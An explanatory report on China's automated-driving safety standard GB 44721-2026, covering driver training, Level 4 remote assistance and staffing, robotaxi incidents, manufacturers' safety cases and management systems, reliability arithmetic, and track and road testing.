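In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness gave 90 people an introduction to the same Level 2 system under one of two invented names. The introduction to "AutonoDrive" emphasised capability and convenience, while the one to "DriveAssist" emphasised limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system and was more willing to do distracting things while using it. The experiment cannot show whether the name or the explanation mattered more, because both changed together. It shows that training can be accurate in substance and still leave people overconfident, so the effect of a rule that merely requires training depends heavily on what the training covers and emphasises.

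In *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), Forster, Hergeth and colleagues gave 24 participants general information, an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial before they used an automated system in a driving simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved participants' understanding and their handling of the controls. This is encouraging for the Chinese disclosure rules, but each group had only about eight people. They had also just studied the material at the researchers' request, whereas owners at home may never open the manual.

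Users can also forget what they have been told. In *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control in Relation to Initial Information* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013), 51 people drove a simulated 56 km motorway route three times over six weeks. Some had read a correct description of the cruise control, and others had read one that left out problems or idealised the system. With experience, everyone's understanding moved towards the correct description, but people tended to forget limitations that they had read about and never encountered while driving.

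This is the best evidence for some kind of refresher, because the most dangerous limits of an L3 system may be ones its owner doesn't encounter in months of ordinary commuting. It also suggests that the refresher should focus on rare situations. A driver who has answered ten planned takeover requests at the end of the motorway probably doesn't need a reminder about those, but may have forgotten that the car can stop by itself after a severe failure without issuing a request.

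### When confirmation becomes a reflex

Repeating a confirmation can teach people to press the button without reading. In *Trained to Accept?*, a field experiment with some 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and layout of a consent request. Users accepted more often when the request resembled a software licence agreement, and more than half responded in under eight seconds, too fast to have read it all. These users cared enough about privacy to install a special tool, and a driver who wants to get out of a car park has even less reason to read.

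Frequent requests could also lead drivers to dismiss the important ones. Suppose a driver has to confirm twelve scheduled requests in a year and six more after updates, and only two of those updates change how the driver should behave. The other sixteen requests contain nothing new, so the driver may be used to dismissing them by the time an update stops the system from working in tunnels. The manufacturer could still cite all eighteen recorded confirmations in a dispute with the driver.

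The objection is weaker against the initial training, which a manufacturer can make interactive, and against requests that require a meaningful answer. After an update, the car could display a question about which roads the system now works on and keep the system unavailable until the driver answers correctly. This would take a few seconds and would be harder to answer by habit than a box marked "I understand". The question should appear while the car is parked, since answering it on the motorway would cause the distraction that drivers are trained to avoid.

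## Level 4 vehicles with no driver, and remote assistance

A robotaxi passenger may never have held a driving licence, so a Level 4 system cannot rely on the people on board to deal with a problem. The Level 4 annex in the February 2026 draft covered path planning, driving, detection and remote assistance. Sidley found that the Level 4 requirements were shorter and more general than those for Level 3, and that the draft's few numerical limits applied largely to Level 3.

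An L4 manufacturer has fewer fixed targets to meet than an L3 manufacturer and more to justify in its safety case, even though an L4 car has nobody to correct it. L3 motorway systems were easier to set figures for because they work on one kind of road and the drafters could borrow from an existing UN regulation. L4 covers airport shuttles, city taxis and long-distance lorries, and few numbers would suit them all.

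### Steering wheel, pedals and off switch

An L4 system does not need a driver as its fallback, so a steering wheel and pedals are not necessary for its safety, and a purpose-built robotaxi could in principle leave them out.

City rules can still make manual controls necessary. Shanghai's consultation draft for its new testing rules requires every L4 test vehicle to have both manual and automated modes. It counts remote control as manual operation, so a car with no steering wheel could satisfy that clause. But before a car may run empty, it must also complete road tests with a safety officer in the main driving seat. The officer oversees the automated vehicle and acts in an emergency, and so would need a way to steer it.

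Switching off the system is simpler than at L3, because with no driver to take over, it is safe only when the car is stationary. A passenger who feels ill needs a way to ask the car to stop, and the system should then choose where.

The owner of a private L4 car with a steering wheel may take over driving but never has to, and might try to take over after drinking. The manufacturer therefore has to decide when the car should accept a takeover.

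### Watching over passengers

Press accounts of the June 2026 draft describe a duty to watch for risks to passengers, such as an unfastened seat belt. A taxi driver would notice the belt and say something, but a car with no driver needs belt and seat sensors and a rule for how to respond to their readings.

Before departure, the car can wait for passengers to fasten their seat belts. If a passenger unbuckles on an urban expressway, stopping in the lane would be more dangerous than driving on, so it makes more sense for the car to give a spoken warning, slow down and leave a larger gap to the car ahead. The system's own braking is part of the risk. In a stop at 7 m/s², an unbelted passenger who slides one metre before hitting the seat in front reaches it at about 13 km/h.

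Passengers in a stopped robotaxi may be frightened. Besides an alert that the car is stopping or has crashed, they need to know how to reach somebody and whether to stay inside, which depends on the traffic next to the door.

Shanghai's draft also requires some explanation before the trip. An operator that wants to carry people in the demonstration stage must submit a written risk notice and an emergency plan. Volunteer passengers must understand the risks and sign an agreement, and a guardian must accompany any minor. These conditions suit a trial with recruited volunteers, but a commercial service that anyone can book by phone will have to give passengers an explanation in the few seconds before the car leaves.

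### Vehicles with standing passengers

According to press accounts, the June draft limits vehicles that carry standing passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. Jerk matters because people can lean against a steady force but stumble when it arrives suddenly. A bus braking at the jerk limit takes 0.48 seconds to reach 2.4 m/s².

For a speed *v* in metres per second, a maximum deceleration *a* and a maximum jerk *j*, the stopping distance once braking begins is:

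*D* = *v*² / 2*a* + *va* / 2*j* − *a*³ / 24*j*²

The last term is about two centimetres here.

| Speed | 2.4 m/s², full braking at once | 2.4 m/s², with the jerk limit | 5 m/s², full braking at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 8 m | 3 m |
| 40 km/h | 26 m | 28 m | 12 m |
| 60 km/h | 58 m | 62 m | 28 m |

Gentle braking more than doubles the stopping distance, so the bus has to drive more slowly wherever its view is short. If a parked van hides everything beyond 15 m and the system reacts in 0.3 seconds, a bus that keeps to both limits can stop within its view from about 26 km/h, compared with about 39 km/h for a car that brakes at 5 m/s².

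A vehicle that kept to the limits in an emergency could kill someone. If a child stepped out 15 m ahead of a bus doing 40 km/h, and the bus immediately braked at 2.4 m/s², it would still be moving at about 26 km/h when it reached the child. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles uses the same two figures but lets the vehicle exceed them in an emergency, and the Chinese limits only make sense with a similar exception.

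Using the exception endangers standing passengers, because braking at 5 m/s² or more will throw them to the floor. A bus that needs emergency braking every week is probably travelling too fast for what its sensors can detect, even if it never hits anyone. An assessor could check this by asking how often the vehicle exceeds the limits per thousand kilometres.

### What a remote assistant may do

The standard allows an L4 car to get help with situations it can't resolve, and TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance. According to Sidley, the February draft allowed remote assistance in situations the system cannot handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests. The draft also limited the remote person's part in the dynamic driving task and required monitoring of the communication link. Press accounts of the June draft describe the same principle, that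 the system may receive help but must do the driving itself and may not depend on the connection.

Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a robotaxi's lane on a street with a solid centre line. The car stops and sends its camera images to a remote assistant, who sees that the lorry's driver is unloading and suggests going round. The car then has to check for oncoming traffic, choose its path and when to go, and brake if a scooter appears. If the connection fails halfway past the lorry, the car finishes passing or stops by itself.

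Definitions from outside China limit remote assistance in much the same way. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry consortium, describes it as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. The British standards body, BSI (2023), excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention, but includes giving the system a revised goal or task.

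A remote assistant who revises the car's goal can come close to driving it. "Go round the lorry" leaves the decisions to the car, but an assistant who draws an exact path and presses "go" has made most of them. An assessor can usefully check whether the car would reject bad advice. If the assistant overlooks a scooter and the car pulls out anyway, the car was in effect relying on the assistant to watch the road.

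### Remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a desk, using video from the car. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 40 km/h travels 3.3 m before it responds to anything the person sees. If the picture freezes for three seconds, the car travels 33 m with nobody watching the road. An L4 system that used remote driving as its fallback would fail the rule on dependence, because the connection could be lost at the same time as a fault that required help.

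Several Chinese cities nevertheless want remote control to be available. Shanghai's draft requires cars without an on-board safety officer to have both remote assistance and remote control, for use when the system cannot drive because of a fault or because the car has reached the edge of its operating area. The cars must also be able to receive emergency instructions from the traffic police. Chongqing's legislation, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly includes takeover by a remote safety officer through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

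The city and national rules can both be followed if the car always brings itself to a safe stop before anyone drives it remotely. A remote driver could then move it off a junction at 5 km/h, a speed at which it travels less than half a metre during a 0.3-second delay. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, which covers L4 shuttles and delivery vehicles on fixed routes, likewise allows remote driving only under very limited conditions.

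One test item in the Shanghai draft fits less well with the national standard. L4 cars must detect priority vehicles or recognise traffic police and "at least" be able to issue a takeover request, the same wording the draft uses for L3 cars. In an empty car, that request could only go to a remote officer. Under the national standard, the car would have to respond safely to the police officer's signal even if nobody answered the request.

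### How many cars one person may oversee

The standard covers vehicle approval and leaves staffing to transport and city authorities. Shanghai's final measures, effective from 30 October 2026, set a default of one remote safety officer for each driverless car. With approval, an operator may assign one officer to as many as three cars. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, requires at least one officer for every three cars.

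The common figure of one remote safety officer for every three vehicles comes from the transport ministry's trial guidelines, which allow driverless taxis to use remote officers and set that ratio as the minimum. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that other automated passenger and freight services must have trained safety staff on board. A driverless bus or lorry could therefore meet GB 44721-2026 and still need an employee on board. The national pilot for approved L3 and L4 models is stricter still and requires a safety officer in the driving seat, according to Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) of the law firm Han Kun.

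One officer can easily handle three cars when their problems arise separately. If each car needs help for two minutes every two hours, the officer is busy about 5 per cent of the time, and a car that calls has roughly a 3 per cent chance of finding the officer busy with another. Operators can reasonably argue from such figures that one officer could oversee more cars. This calculation doesn't hold if one fault stops the whole fleet, because every car then calls at once.

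Operators may also have to send staff to a driverless vehicle that cannot move. Shanghai's consultation draft gave them two hours to do so, and the final text cut this to 15 minutes. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 300 would reach the stranded car in 15 minutes, compared with 2,400 in two hours. The shorter limit may push operators to keep crews near their service areas.

### Robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026

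The public record of Chinese robotaxi incidents is probably incomplete. Sidley mentions allegations that the authorities censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles, and says that Beijing and some other cities have pulled back from unrestricted operation. Three incidents attracted wide attention.

On 6 August 2025, an Apollo Go car with a passenger aboard drove into a deep construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was unhurt. News reports at the time did not explain how the car got past the edge of the site. Holes are hard for roof sensors to detect because nothing rises above the road surface to reflect a signal. A sensor mounted 1.8 m high and 20 m from a three-metre-wide hole can detect only the top 27 cm of the far wall. The requirements to detect the road surface and its edges, and to have a reasonable strategy for areas the sensors cannot see, are directly relevant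 to this case. A competent and attentive driver would also have slowed down for any fences or cones.

In Zhuzhou, Hunan province, a robotaxi run by the mobility company Hello hit and seriously injured two pedestrians on 6 December 2025. Early reports gave no technical cause, and local authorities began an investigation. Under the benchmark, an assessor would have to ask whether an attentive driver would have seen the pedestrians and braked in time. People were reportedly trapped under the car, so the duty to stop after a collision is also important. A remote assistant could help by checking the cameras before the car moves again.

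The largest stoppage occurred in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when around a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic, some with passengers inside. Wuhan police reported no injuries and, after a preliminary investigation, attributed the stoppage to a system failure. MIIT's consultation on the first draft was still open at the time.

"System failure" could mean several things, and different clauses would apply to each. If the cars stopped because they lost contact with a central server, they depended on a link in the way the remote assistance rule forbids. If the same software fault disabled every car, compliance would depend on whether each had a backup able to complete the minimum risk manoeuvre. In either case, a car that stops in a live lane has not reached a safe area clear of traffic, which Sun Hang described to Tang as the target for L4.

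Remote staff could not have dealt with a hundred cars quickly. With one officer for every three cars, 34 people would have been on duty. If each call took five minutes, the last passengers would have waited ten minutes to speak to anyone. Under Shanghai's consultation draft, an incident with wider social impact is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The operator would have to stop its activities at once, report within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days.

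## The manufacturer's safety management system and safety case

GB 44721-2026 requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system and write a safety case for the vehicle. These requirements address dangers that arise from how a company writes, checks and releases its software, which vehicle tests can miss. For example, a laboratory could test one Apollo Go car for a week without finding a fault that could stop a hundred of them at once.

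A crash in the United States shows how a manufacturer's safety management system and safety case are connected. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager or formal safety plan. A track test with a dummy on a marked crossing would have missed the software's error, but an inspector who asked how the company had compiled its list of pedestrian behaviour might have found it.

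*开展准入管理 推动智能网联汽车产业创新发展* (2021), MIIT's explanation of an earlier market-access policy, already distinguished between random part failures, fault-free systems that are inadequate for the road, cyberattacks, and new risks introduced by software updates. Attacks and updates can come years after a car has passed its approval tests. In *首部自动驾驶强制性国标* (Wang Shuaiguo, 2026), Tsinghua University professor Li Jun says that supervision is moving from a single check before sale to collecting evidence throughout a product's life.

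### The four parts of the management system

According to MIIT's announcement, the safety management system has four parts: safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. Civil aviation uses the same first three, but its fourth is "safety promotion", meaning training and communication. In the Chinese report *自动驾驶首部强标落地* (Ge and Xiao, 2026), Gu Gongyao, a vice president of the driving-software supplier Momenta, also lists the management of design and development, of production, and of safety after deployment. The manufacturer has to apply the four parts at each of these three stages of a product's life.

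A safety policy sets out who is responsible and who can overrule whom. If an engineer finds a serious fault three weeks before a launch, the policy should name a person with the authority to postpone it. An inspector could ask for an example of someone using that authority. The policy also has to provide for staff. The government's 2023 guide for pilot projects, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, required manufacturers to have full-time teams for hardware and software faults, for inadequate performance that occurs without a fault, for cybersecurity and data security, and for software updates.

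Risk management means finding hazards, judging how serious they are and reducing them. Assurance means checking that the measures work, and improvement means using what the company learns to change its products and procedures. Ge and Xiao report that the system must cover development, production, suppliers, over-the-air updates and the handling of accidents after sale. The table follows a hypothetical forward radar through those stages.

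| Stage | Risk management: a hazard | Assurance: a check | Improvement: a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The radar confuses a stopped car with the bridge above it | Test both together on a track and in simulation | Add the scene to the tests for later models |
| Production | A worker mounts the radar one degree off | Measure the alignment of every car | Redesign the bracket so that it fits only one way |
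| Supply chain | The supplier changes the radar's internal software | Retest before accepting the new version | Require notice of every change in the contract |
| Software update | A new noise filter also removes slow cyclists | Repeat the old tests, then release to a few cars | Add slow cyclists to the release tests |
| After sale | Stone chips weaken the signal over the years | Compare detection range in old and new cars | Inspect the radar at each service |

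A production error of one degree shifts an object's apparent position by 2.3 m at a distance of 130 m, enough to place a stopped car in the next lane.

Suppliers are hard to control because a carmaker may not know exactly what is inside the parts it buys. The 2023 guide required a database of the companies that make a car model's sensing, decision-making and control systems, with performance data for each system. The database helps the carmaker find the affected models quickly if a supplier reports a bad batch of radars.

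According to MIIT's announcement, manufacturers must also run their own simulation, track and road tests during development, and have adequate resources for them. A company must therefore do serious testing before the independent laboratory does.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The safety case applies this work to one product. According to Internet Info Agency, the June 2026 draft requires it to be structured as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the vehicle that could be false. Evidence is a test result, calculation or record, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.

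Suppose a car detects a stationary vehicle in all 300 of its test runs. This result supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system misses fewer than one in a hundred, but only if the runs are independent of one another and resemble the roads where customers will drive. If all 300 took place on dry afternoons, the results are valid for those conditions but provide no evidence about wet nights, so they do not support the broader claim.

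A complete safety case is a tree of such claims. The top claim might be that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and attentive driver, and the branches cover ordinary driving, hazards, faults and users. According to 智车科技's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), Aurora, an American company that develops driverless lorries, adopted this method because no single piece of evidence can prove that a vehicle is safe.

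### One branch in full: a failed forward sensor

For example, a manufacturer might claim that a failed forward sensor does not cause a crash in its Level 3 car. The car has one radar and one camera facing forward. It detects a stationary car at 130 m when both sensors work and at 100 m with the camera alone.

An assessor would first ask what "failed" includes. A radar can go silent, repeat its last reading, drift out of alignment or report objects that do not exist. A false object might make the car brake hard and a lorry hit it from behind, so the claim has to cover that kind of crash too. The manufacturer can then divide the claim into smaller ones. The table lists those for the radar, and the camera needs a similar set.

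| Smaller claim | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|
| The system notices the radar's failure in time | Logs from tests in which engineers cut the radar's power, froze its output, tilted it and fed it false objects |
| The camera alone detects a stationary car at 100 m | Detection distances by day, at night and in rain, with every miss included |
| The car can stop within 100 m | Braking tests on dry and wet tracks, and simulations at other speeds |
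| One cause does not disable both sensors | Power and wiring diagrams, and an analysis of dirt, heat, spray and shared software |
| The car hands over or stops safely afterwards | Takeover requests and minimum risk manoeuvres with the radar disconnected |
| Cars on sale match the car in the tests | Alignment records from the factory and a list of hardware and software versions |

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the third of these. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the radar fails just before a stationary car comes within its range. The system then first detects the stationary car through the camera, at 100 m. If the system takes half a second to react, the car has 83 m left in which to stop and must brake at 6.7 m/s², which a modern car can do on a dry road.

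On a wet road where the tyres allow only 3.9 m/s² of braking, the car would hit the obstacle at about 77 km/h. The claim is therefore false in the rain, even if the car passed every test on a dry track. The manufacturer could exclude rain from the operating conditions or add another long-range sensor. It could also limit the speed on such a road to about 94 km/h whenever the system is active, rather than the 108 km/h that a working range of 130 m would permit. The limit has to apply before the radar fails, because there may be no time to slow down afterwards.

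The claim about shared causes is harder to test. Heavy spray from a lorry can blind the camera and weaken the radar signal at the same time. The manufacturer then cannot rely on the backup argument and needs another one, for example that the system recognises the spray early and increases its distance from the lorry.

### What the annex requires in the file

The annex on the safety case was the longest part of the February draft, at 17 of 62 pages. Ge and Xiao's account and Sidley's give its main contents:

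- *System description.* The manufacturer describes what the system does, the conditions for switching it on and off, its hardware and software components, and its links to the rest of the vehicle.
- *Hazards.* The manufacturer summarises its hazard analysis and explains for each risk how it has reduced, mitigated or accepted it.
- *Safety concept.* This part explains how the design keeps the vehicle safe when something goes wrong, and so would include redundancy, meaning backup sensors, computers, power supplies, brakes and steering.
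- *Verification and validation.* The manufacturer sets the criteria and targets for its tests and reports the evidence. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is good enough for real roads.

The word "accepted" means the manufacturer can leave some risks in place. An assessor should look closely at these risks, because the manufacturer can accept them even when other road users will bear them.

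The file must also justify the simulation tools. Internet Info Agency reports that the June draft requires simulated results to be consistent with tests of real vehicles. Suppose a car stops 3 m short of a dummy in a track test but 5 m short in a simulation of the same test. If the simulation then shows the car missing a cyclist by 1 m in a scenario not tested on a track, the real car might hit the cyclist. The manufacturer has to measure this kind of error and leave a safety margin larger than the error.

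### Ten failures in a billion hours

Sidley found that the February draft sorts hazard scenarios by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a scale from A to D defined in the electronics standard ISO 26262. Engineers assign a level based on how badly a failure could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and whether someone could still control it.

Sudden loss of steering on a motorway is rated ASIL D, the strictest class, because it can kill people, L3 cars spend much of their time on motorways, and a driver who is reading cannot correct the car in time. The same failure would be rated one class lower if a supervising driver could usually correct it, so a car that frees its driver from watching the road needs more reliable hardware.

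Press accounts have linked the Chinese standard to ASIL D and its hardware target of fewer than 10 failures per billion hours. The target applies to each safety goal, such as "the car does not lose its steering", and counts only random hardware failures that would violate that goal. Less dangerous faults, such as one that stops the system from switching on, do not need ASIL D. If a million cars each use the system for 500 hours a year, the target allows fewer than five such failures a year across the fleet.

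Few single components are that reliable, so manufacturers use two. Suppose each of two steering controllers has λ dangerous failures per hour, and the car needs a time *T* to stop after the first one fails. If a fraction β of failures disables both at once, the approximate rate at which the car loses both is:

*r* = 2λ²*T* + βλ

If λ is one failure per 100,000 hours, or 10,000 per billion hours, and *T* is 30 seconds, the first term, for two separate failures within that time, is about 0.002 per billion hours. If 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the second term is 100 per billion hours, ten times the target. To meet the target, the manufacturer would have to bring the shared fraction below 0.1 per cent, for example by using separate power supplies and routing the cables apart.

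The calculation also assumes that the car detects the first failure immediately. If it checked a silent backup controller only once every 500 hours, a failed backup would go undetected for 250 hours on average. The main controller would then fail with no working backup about 25 times per billion hours, which also misses the target. The self-monitoring requirement in the 2024 standard is therefore as important as the second controller.

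### Errors by a learned driving model

Many driving systems now use neural networks, which learn from examples how to recognise objects or choose a path. Such a network can mistake an overturned white lorry for open sky even when its hardware works perfectly. No component has failed, so the error does not count towards the ten failures per billion hours.

Hardware failures have a rate per hour because parts wear out or break at random. A learned model makes errors in particular situations and usually repeats them when those situations recur, so its error rate depends on where the car drives. A model that misreads tunnel entrances might be nearly faultless in flat Shanghai suburbs and dangerous in mountainous Chongqing.

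Test driving alone could not prove such a low error rate either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous errors occur fewer than ten times per billion hours, a fleet would need to drive for about 300 million hours without one. Ten thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take just over eight years to do that.

Backups also help less, because two computers that run the same model will both misread the lorry. Separately written software can share weaknesses too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million test cases, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict. Two neural networks trained on similar road footage could have the same problem. A different kind of check may protect better, such as a simple rule to brake whenever the radar confirms a solid object in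 the car's path, regardless of the model's output.

China has a separate recommended standard, GB/T 43267, for hazards that arise without a fault. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, another standard is being prepared for analyzing both these hazards and those caused by faults in automated driving. In November 2026 the national automotive committee published six draft guidance documents on artificial intelligence in vehicles. Two of them cover developing and testing end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. The documents would only be guidance, so a manufacturer still has to explain in its safety case why its evidence about the model is sufficient.

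### After the car is sold

Once its vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor how they perform, report serious events and correct faults. International guidance also treats this work as part of proving safety. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* covers activities after deployment as well as design and testing.

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made a system worse. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 100 km a day and normally brake hard twice per 10,000 km. In ten days the manufacturer would expect 200 instances of hard braking, give or take about 30, so a rise to 300 after an update would be obvious. If the same fleet normally has one injury crash per five million kilometres, the manufacturer would expect 0.2 crashes in ten days. A similar increase would raise that to 0.3, a change too small to detect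 in that time.

Hard braking does not reveal every failure, since a system that fails to notice pedestrians will not brake for them. Manufacturers also need complaints, insurance claims and reports from outsiders. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used bus cameras to document about twenty cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software that December. The district had reported further cases after an earlier fix, so manufacturers also have to check that their fixes work on the road.

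Unless the authorities have their own data, they depend on the company to report honestly. After a 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise omitted from its report to the American road safety regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and later admitted that the report was false. It also recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

A planned Chinese standard would make such omissions harder. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes it as a mandatory specification for exchanging safety-event data among vehicles, company platforms and a national supervision platform. The project began on 30 September 2026 and is scheduled to take 18 months, so the standard is unlikely to appear before spring 2028, nine months after GB 44721-2026 takes effect. Until then, the authorities will have to rely more on companies' own reports, accident investigations and the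 periodic reviews of management systems that Xiao and Ge describe.

Before correcting a fault, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system, for example by making it unavailable in rain. It then has to find the cause, change the software or hardware, repeat the affected tests and revise the safety case. Under the draft traffic law, the authorities could also order a manufacturer to suspend a dangerous system or recall the cars.

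### Can a company argue fairly about its own product?

The manufacturer writes the safety case for a car it wants to sell. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer from the 1986 experiment, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence rather than for ways the system could kill someone, as a good hazard analysis requires. Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods of certification.

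In the worst known example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the company had presented the work as complete when about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety case could have exposed the design flaws behind the fire, but preparing it had become a paperwork exercise.

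Haddon-Cave's inquiry proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Supporters can also point to the North Sea oil industry, where an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every operator prepare a safety case, because following detailed rules had not made operators examine the dangers of their own installations. Automated vehicles present a similar difficulty, since a manufacturer knows its software far better than the people who write national standards.

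Independent review is the usual safeguard against bias, but it can fail. The Nimrod project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. A reviewer needs enough time and expertise to challenge the argument, and must not depend on the manufacturer for future work. In the radar example, a useful reviewer would ask for the wet-road calculation even if the file contained 300 successful tests. The wording of the Chinese rules makes this harder because the February draft, as Sidley points out, does not define terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". The text therefore does not settle whether 300 tests are enough.

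The June draft also requires traceability, which means that anyone can follow a claim to the exact test, vehicle and software version behind it. If an update changes the camera software, the manufacturer can see at once that the claim about detection at 100 m needs new evidence. However, traceability does not reveal hazards that nobody thought of, and a large file with perfect cross-references can give false confidence.

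Field data can reveal such a hazard, but somebody has to act on it. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The regulator relied on revised instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and a second aircraft crashed five months later, killing 157 people. A carmaker can usually disable an automated driving system remotely within hours, which is much easier than grounding an airliner. Its safety case could therefore state which findings would make it do so, such as two collisions with the same cause, before anyone has to weigh them against sales.

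## How a vehicle is tested and approved, and from what date

Ge and Xiao report that the consultation draft requires the manufacturer to give the regulator a complete safety case before a new L3 or L4 model can go on sale. The table shows who performs each of the three checks and how an L3 motorway car might fail it.

| Check | Who performs it | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company's assurance capability | Inspectors | Nobody can show who approved the last software release |
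| The safety case | Inspectors | The system works in rain, but the file has no evidence from wet roads |
| Confirmation tests | Third-party laboratory | The car hits a dummy that an attentive driver would have avoided |

MIIT's announcement assigns only the confirmation tests to a third party. It does not name the inspectors for the other two checks, but MIIT will probably appoint them because it enforces the standard. The announcement also gives no pass marks, so the failures in the table are illustrations. According to Sidley, a manufacturer also needs a China Compulsory Certificate before it can sell or import a vehicle.

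### Inspecting the company and the file

The 2023 guide for the government's pilot programme gives an idea of what inspectors may ask of a company. It required the company to put one department in charge of developing the product and its production process, with specialists in seven areas, from system architecture to whole-vehicle testing. The company also needed a development workflow that set out each department's duties and covered reviews, verification and validation.

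Under that guide, a carmaker that bought its driving system from a supplier still had to understand the control strategy, hardware and software itself, and know how to diagnose faults. It could not simply refer inspectors to the supplier. An inspector could check this by picking a recent software change and asking the carmaker's own engineers why they made it, what they retested and who signed it off.

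According to MIIT, inspectors assess the "completeness and robustness" of both the company's capability and the safety case. Completeness is fairly easy to check against the annex on the safety case. Robustness presumably means that a conclusion still holds when an assumption behind it changes.

In the earlier example of a failed radar, a car at 120 km/h must brake at 6.7 m/s² because its camera detects a stationary vehicle only at 100 m. If a dirty lens cuts that range to 90 m, the car must brake at 7.6 m/s², which is close to the limit for many cars even on a dry road. An inspector could reasonably send the file back and ask for evidence about dirty lenses, even though the car passed every test with a clean lens.

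### Tests on a closed track

The laboratory follows three recommended standards, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes briefly.

| Standard | Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 41798-2022 | Closed track | The laboratory can repeat a dangerous situation exactly | Few situations, and dummies instead of people |
| GB/T 44719-2024 | Public road | Real traffic behaves in ways nobody planned | Rare dangers may not occur during the test |
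| GB/T 47025-2026 | Simulation | Thousands of variations in a short time | The results are only as good as the model |

The Beijing market regulator's draft local standard for track-testing passenger cars, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, includes tests for traffic signals, road infrastructure and obstacles, pedestrians, other vehicles, emergency avoidance, stopping and takeovers. It also has tests of driverless operation and wireless communication, and an annex on testing at night and in unusual weather.

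Sun Hang told Tang that the national tests include a scenario with an electric bicycle. Suppose a laboratory parks a van beside the lane and sends a dummy on an electric bicycle out from behind it when the car is 10 m away. By the earlier figures, a car needs about 12 m to stop from 40 km/h and 7.5 m from 30 km/h, so a car that slowed to 30 km/h for the van would pass and one still travelling at 40 km/h would fail. If the dummy came out when the car was 15 m away, both cars would pass, and the laboratory could not tell whether either had anticipated the danger.

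The lane-keeping test in UN Regulation No. 157, for example, lasts at least five minutes, which is 10 km of driving at 120 km/h. The other traffic includes a car and a motorcycle. The vehicle passes if it stays in its lane and moves steadily at different speeds and on different curves.

For a sudden event such as the electric bicycle scenario, the number of runs matters more than their duration. If the laboratory requires a car to pass all three runs, one that fails one run in five still has a 51 per cent chance of passing. If the manufacturer may repeat the set of three runs after a failure, the chance of passing within three attempts rises to 88 per cent. A sound procedure would therefore require the manufacturer to find and correct the cause before a retest.

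Running many scenarios makes poor systems more likely to fail. With 30 scenarios and three runs of each, a car that fails one run in 20 has only a 1 per cent chance of passing all 90. But a car that fails one run in 1,000 has a 91 per cent chance of passing, and that failure rate is still far too high for city traffic. If each robotaxi in a fleet of 1,000 met ten electric bicycles a day in awkward situations, the fleet would make about ten mistakes a day.

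### Tests on public roads

Public-road testing exposes the vehicle to real traffic, where delivery riders cut corners, drivers wave one another through, and parked cars cover worn road markings. The laboratory can choose the route and the time of day, but it cannot make a particular hazard occur.

If an awkward event happens once every five hours on average, a 20-hour test has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. For an event that happens once every 500 hours, the chance is only 4 per cent, and extending the test to 100 hours raises it only to 18 per cent. It makes more sense to choose roads and times with varied traffic, and to test rare dangers on a track, than to lengthen the test.

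Road tests also need a rule for scoring interventions by the safety driver. If the driver brakes because a child is standing near the kerb, nobody knows whether the system would have braked a moment later. Counting every intervention as a failure would discourage drivers from acting early. The laboratory could instead replay the recorded scene in simulation without the intervention, if the simulation is accurate enough to trust.

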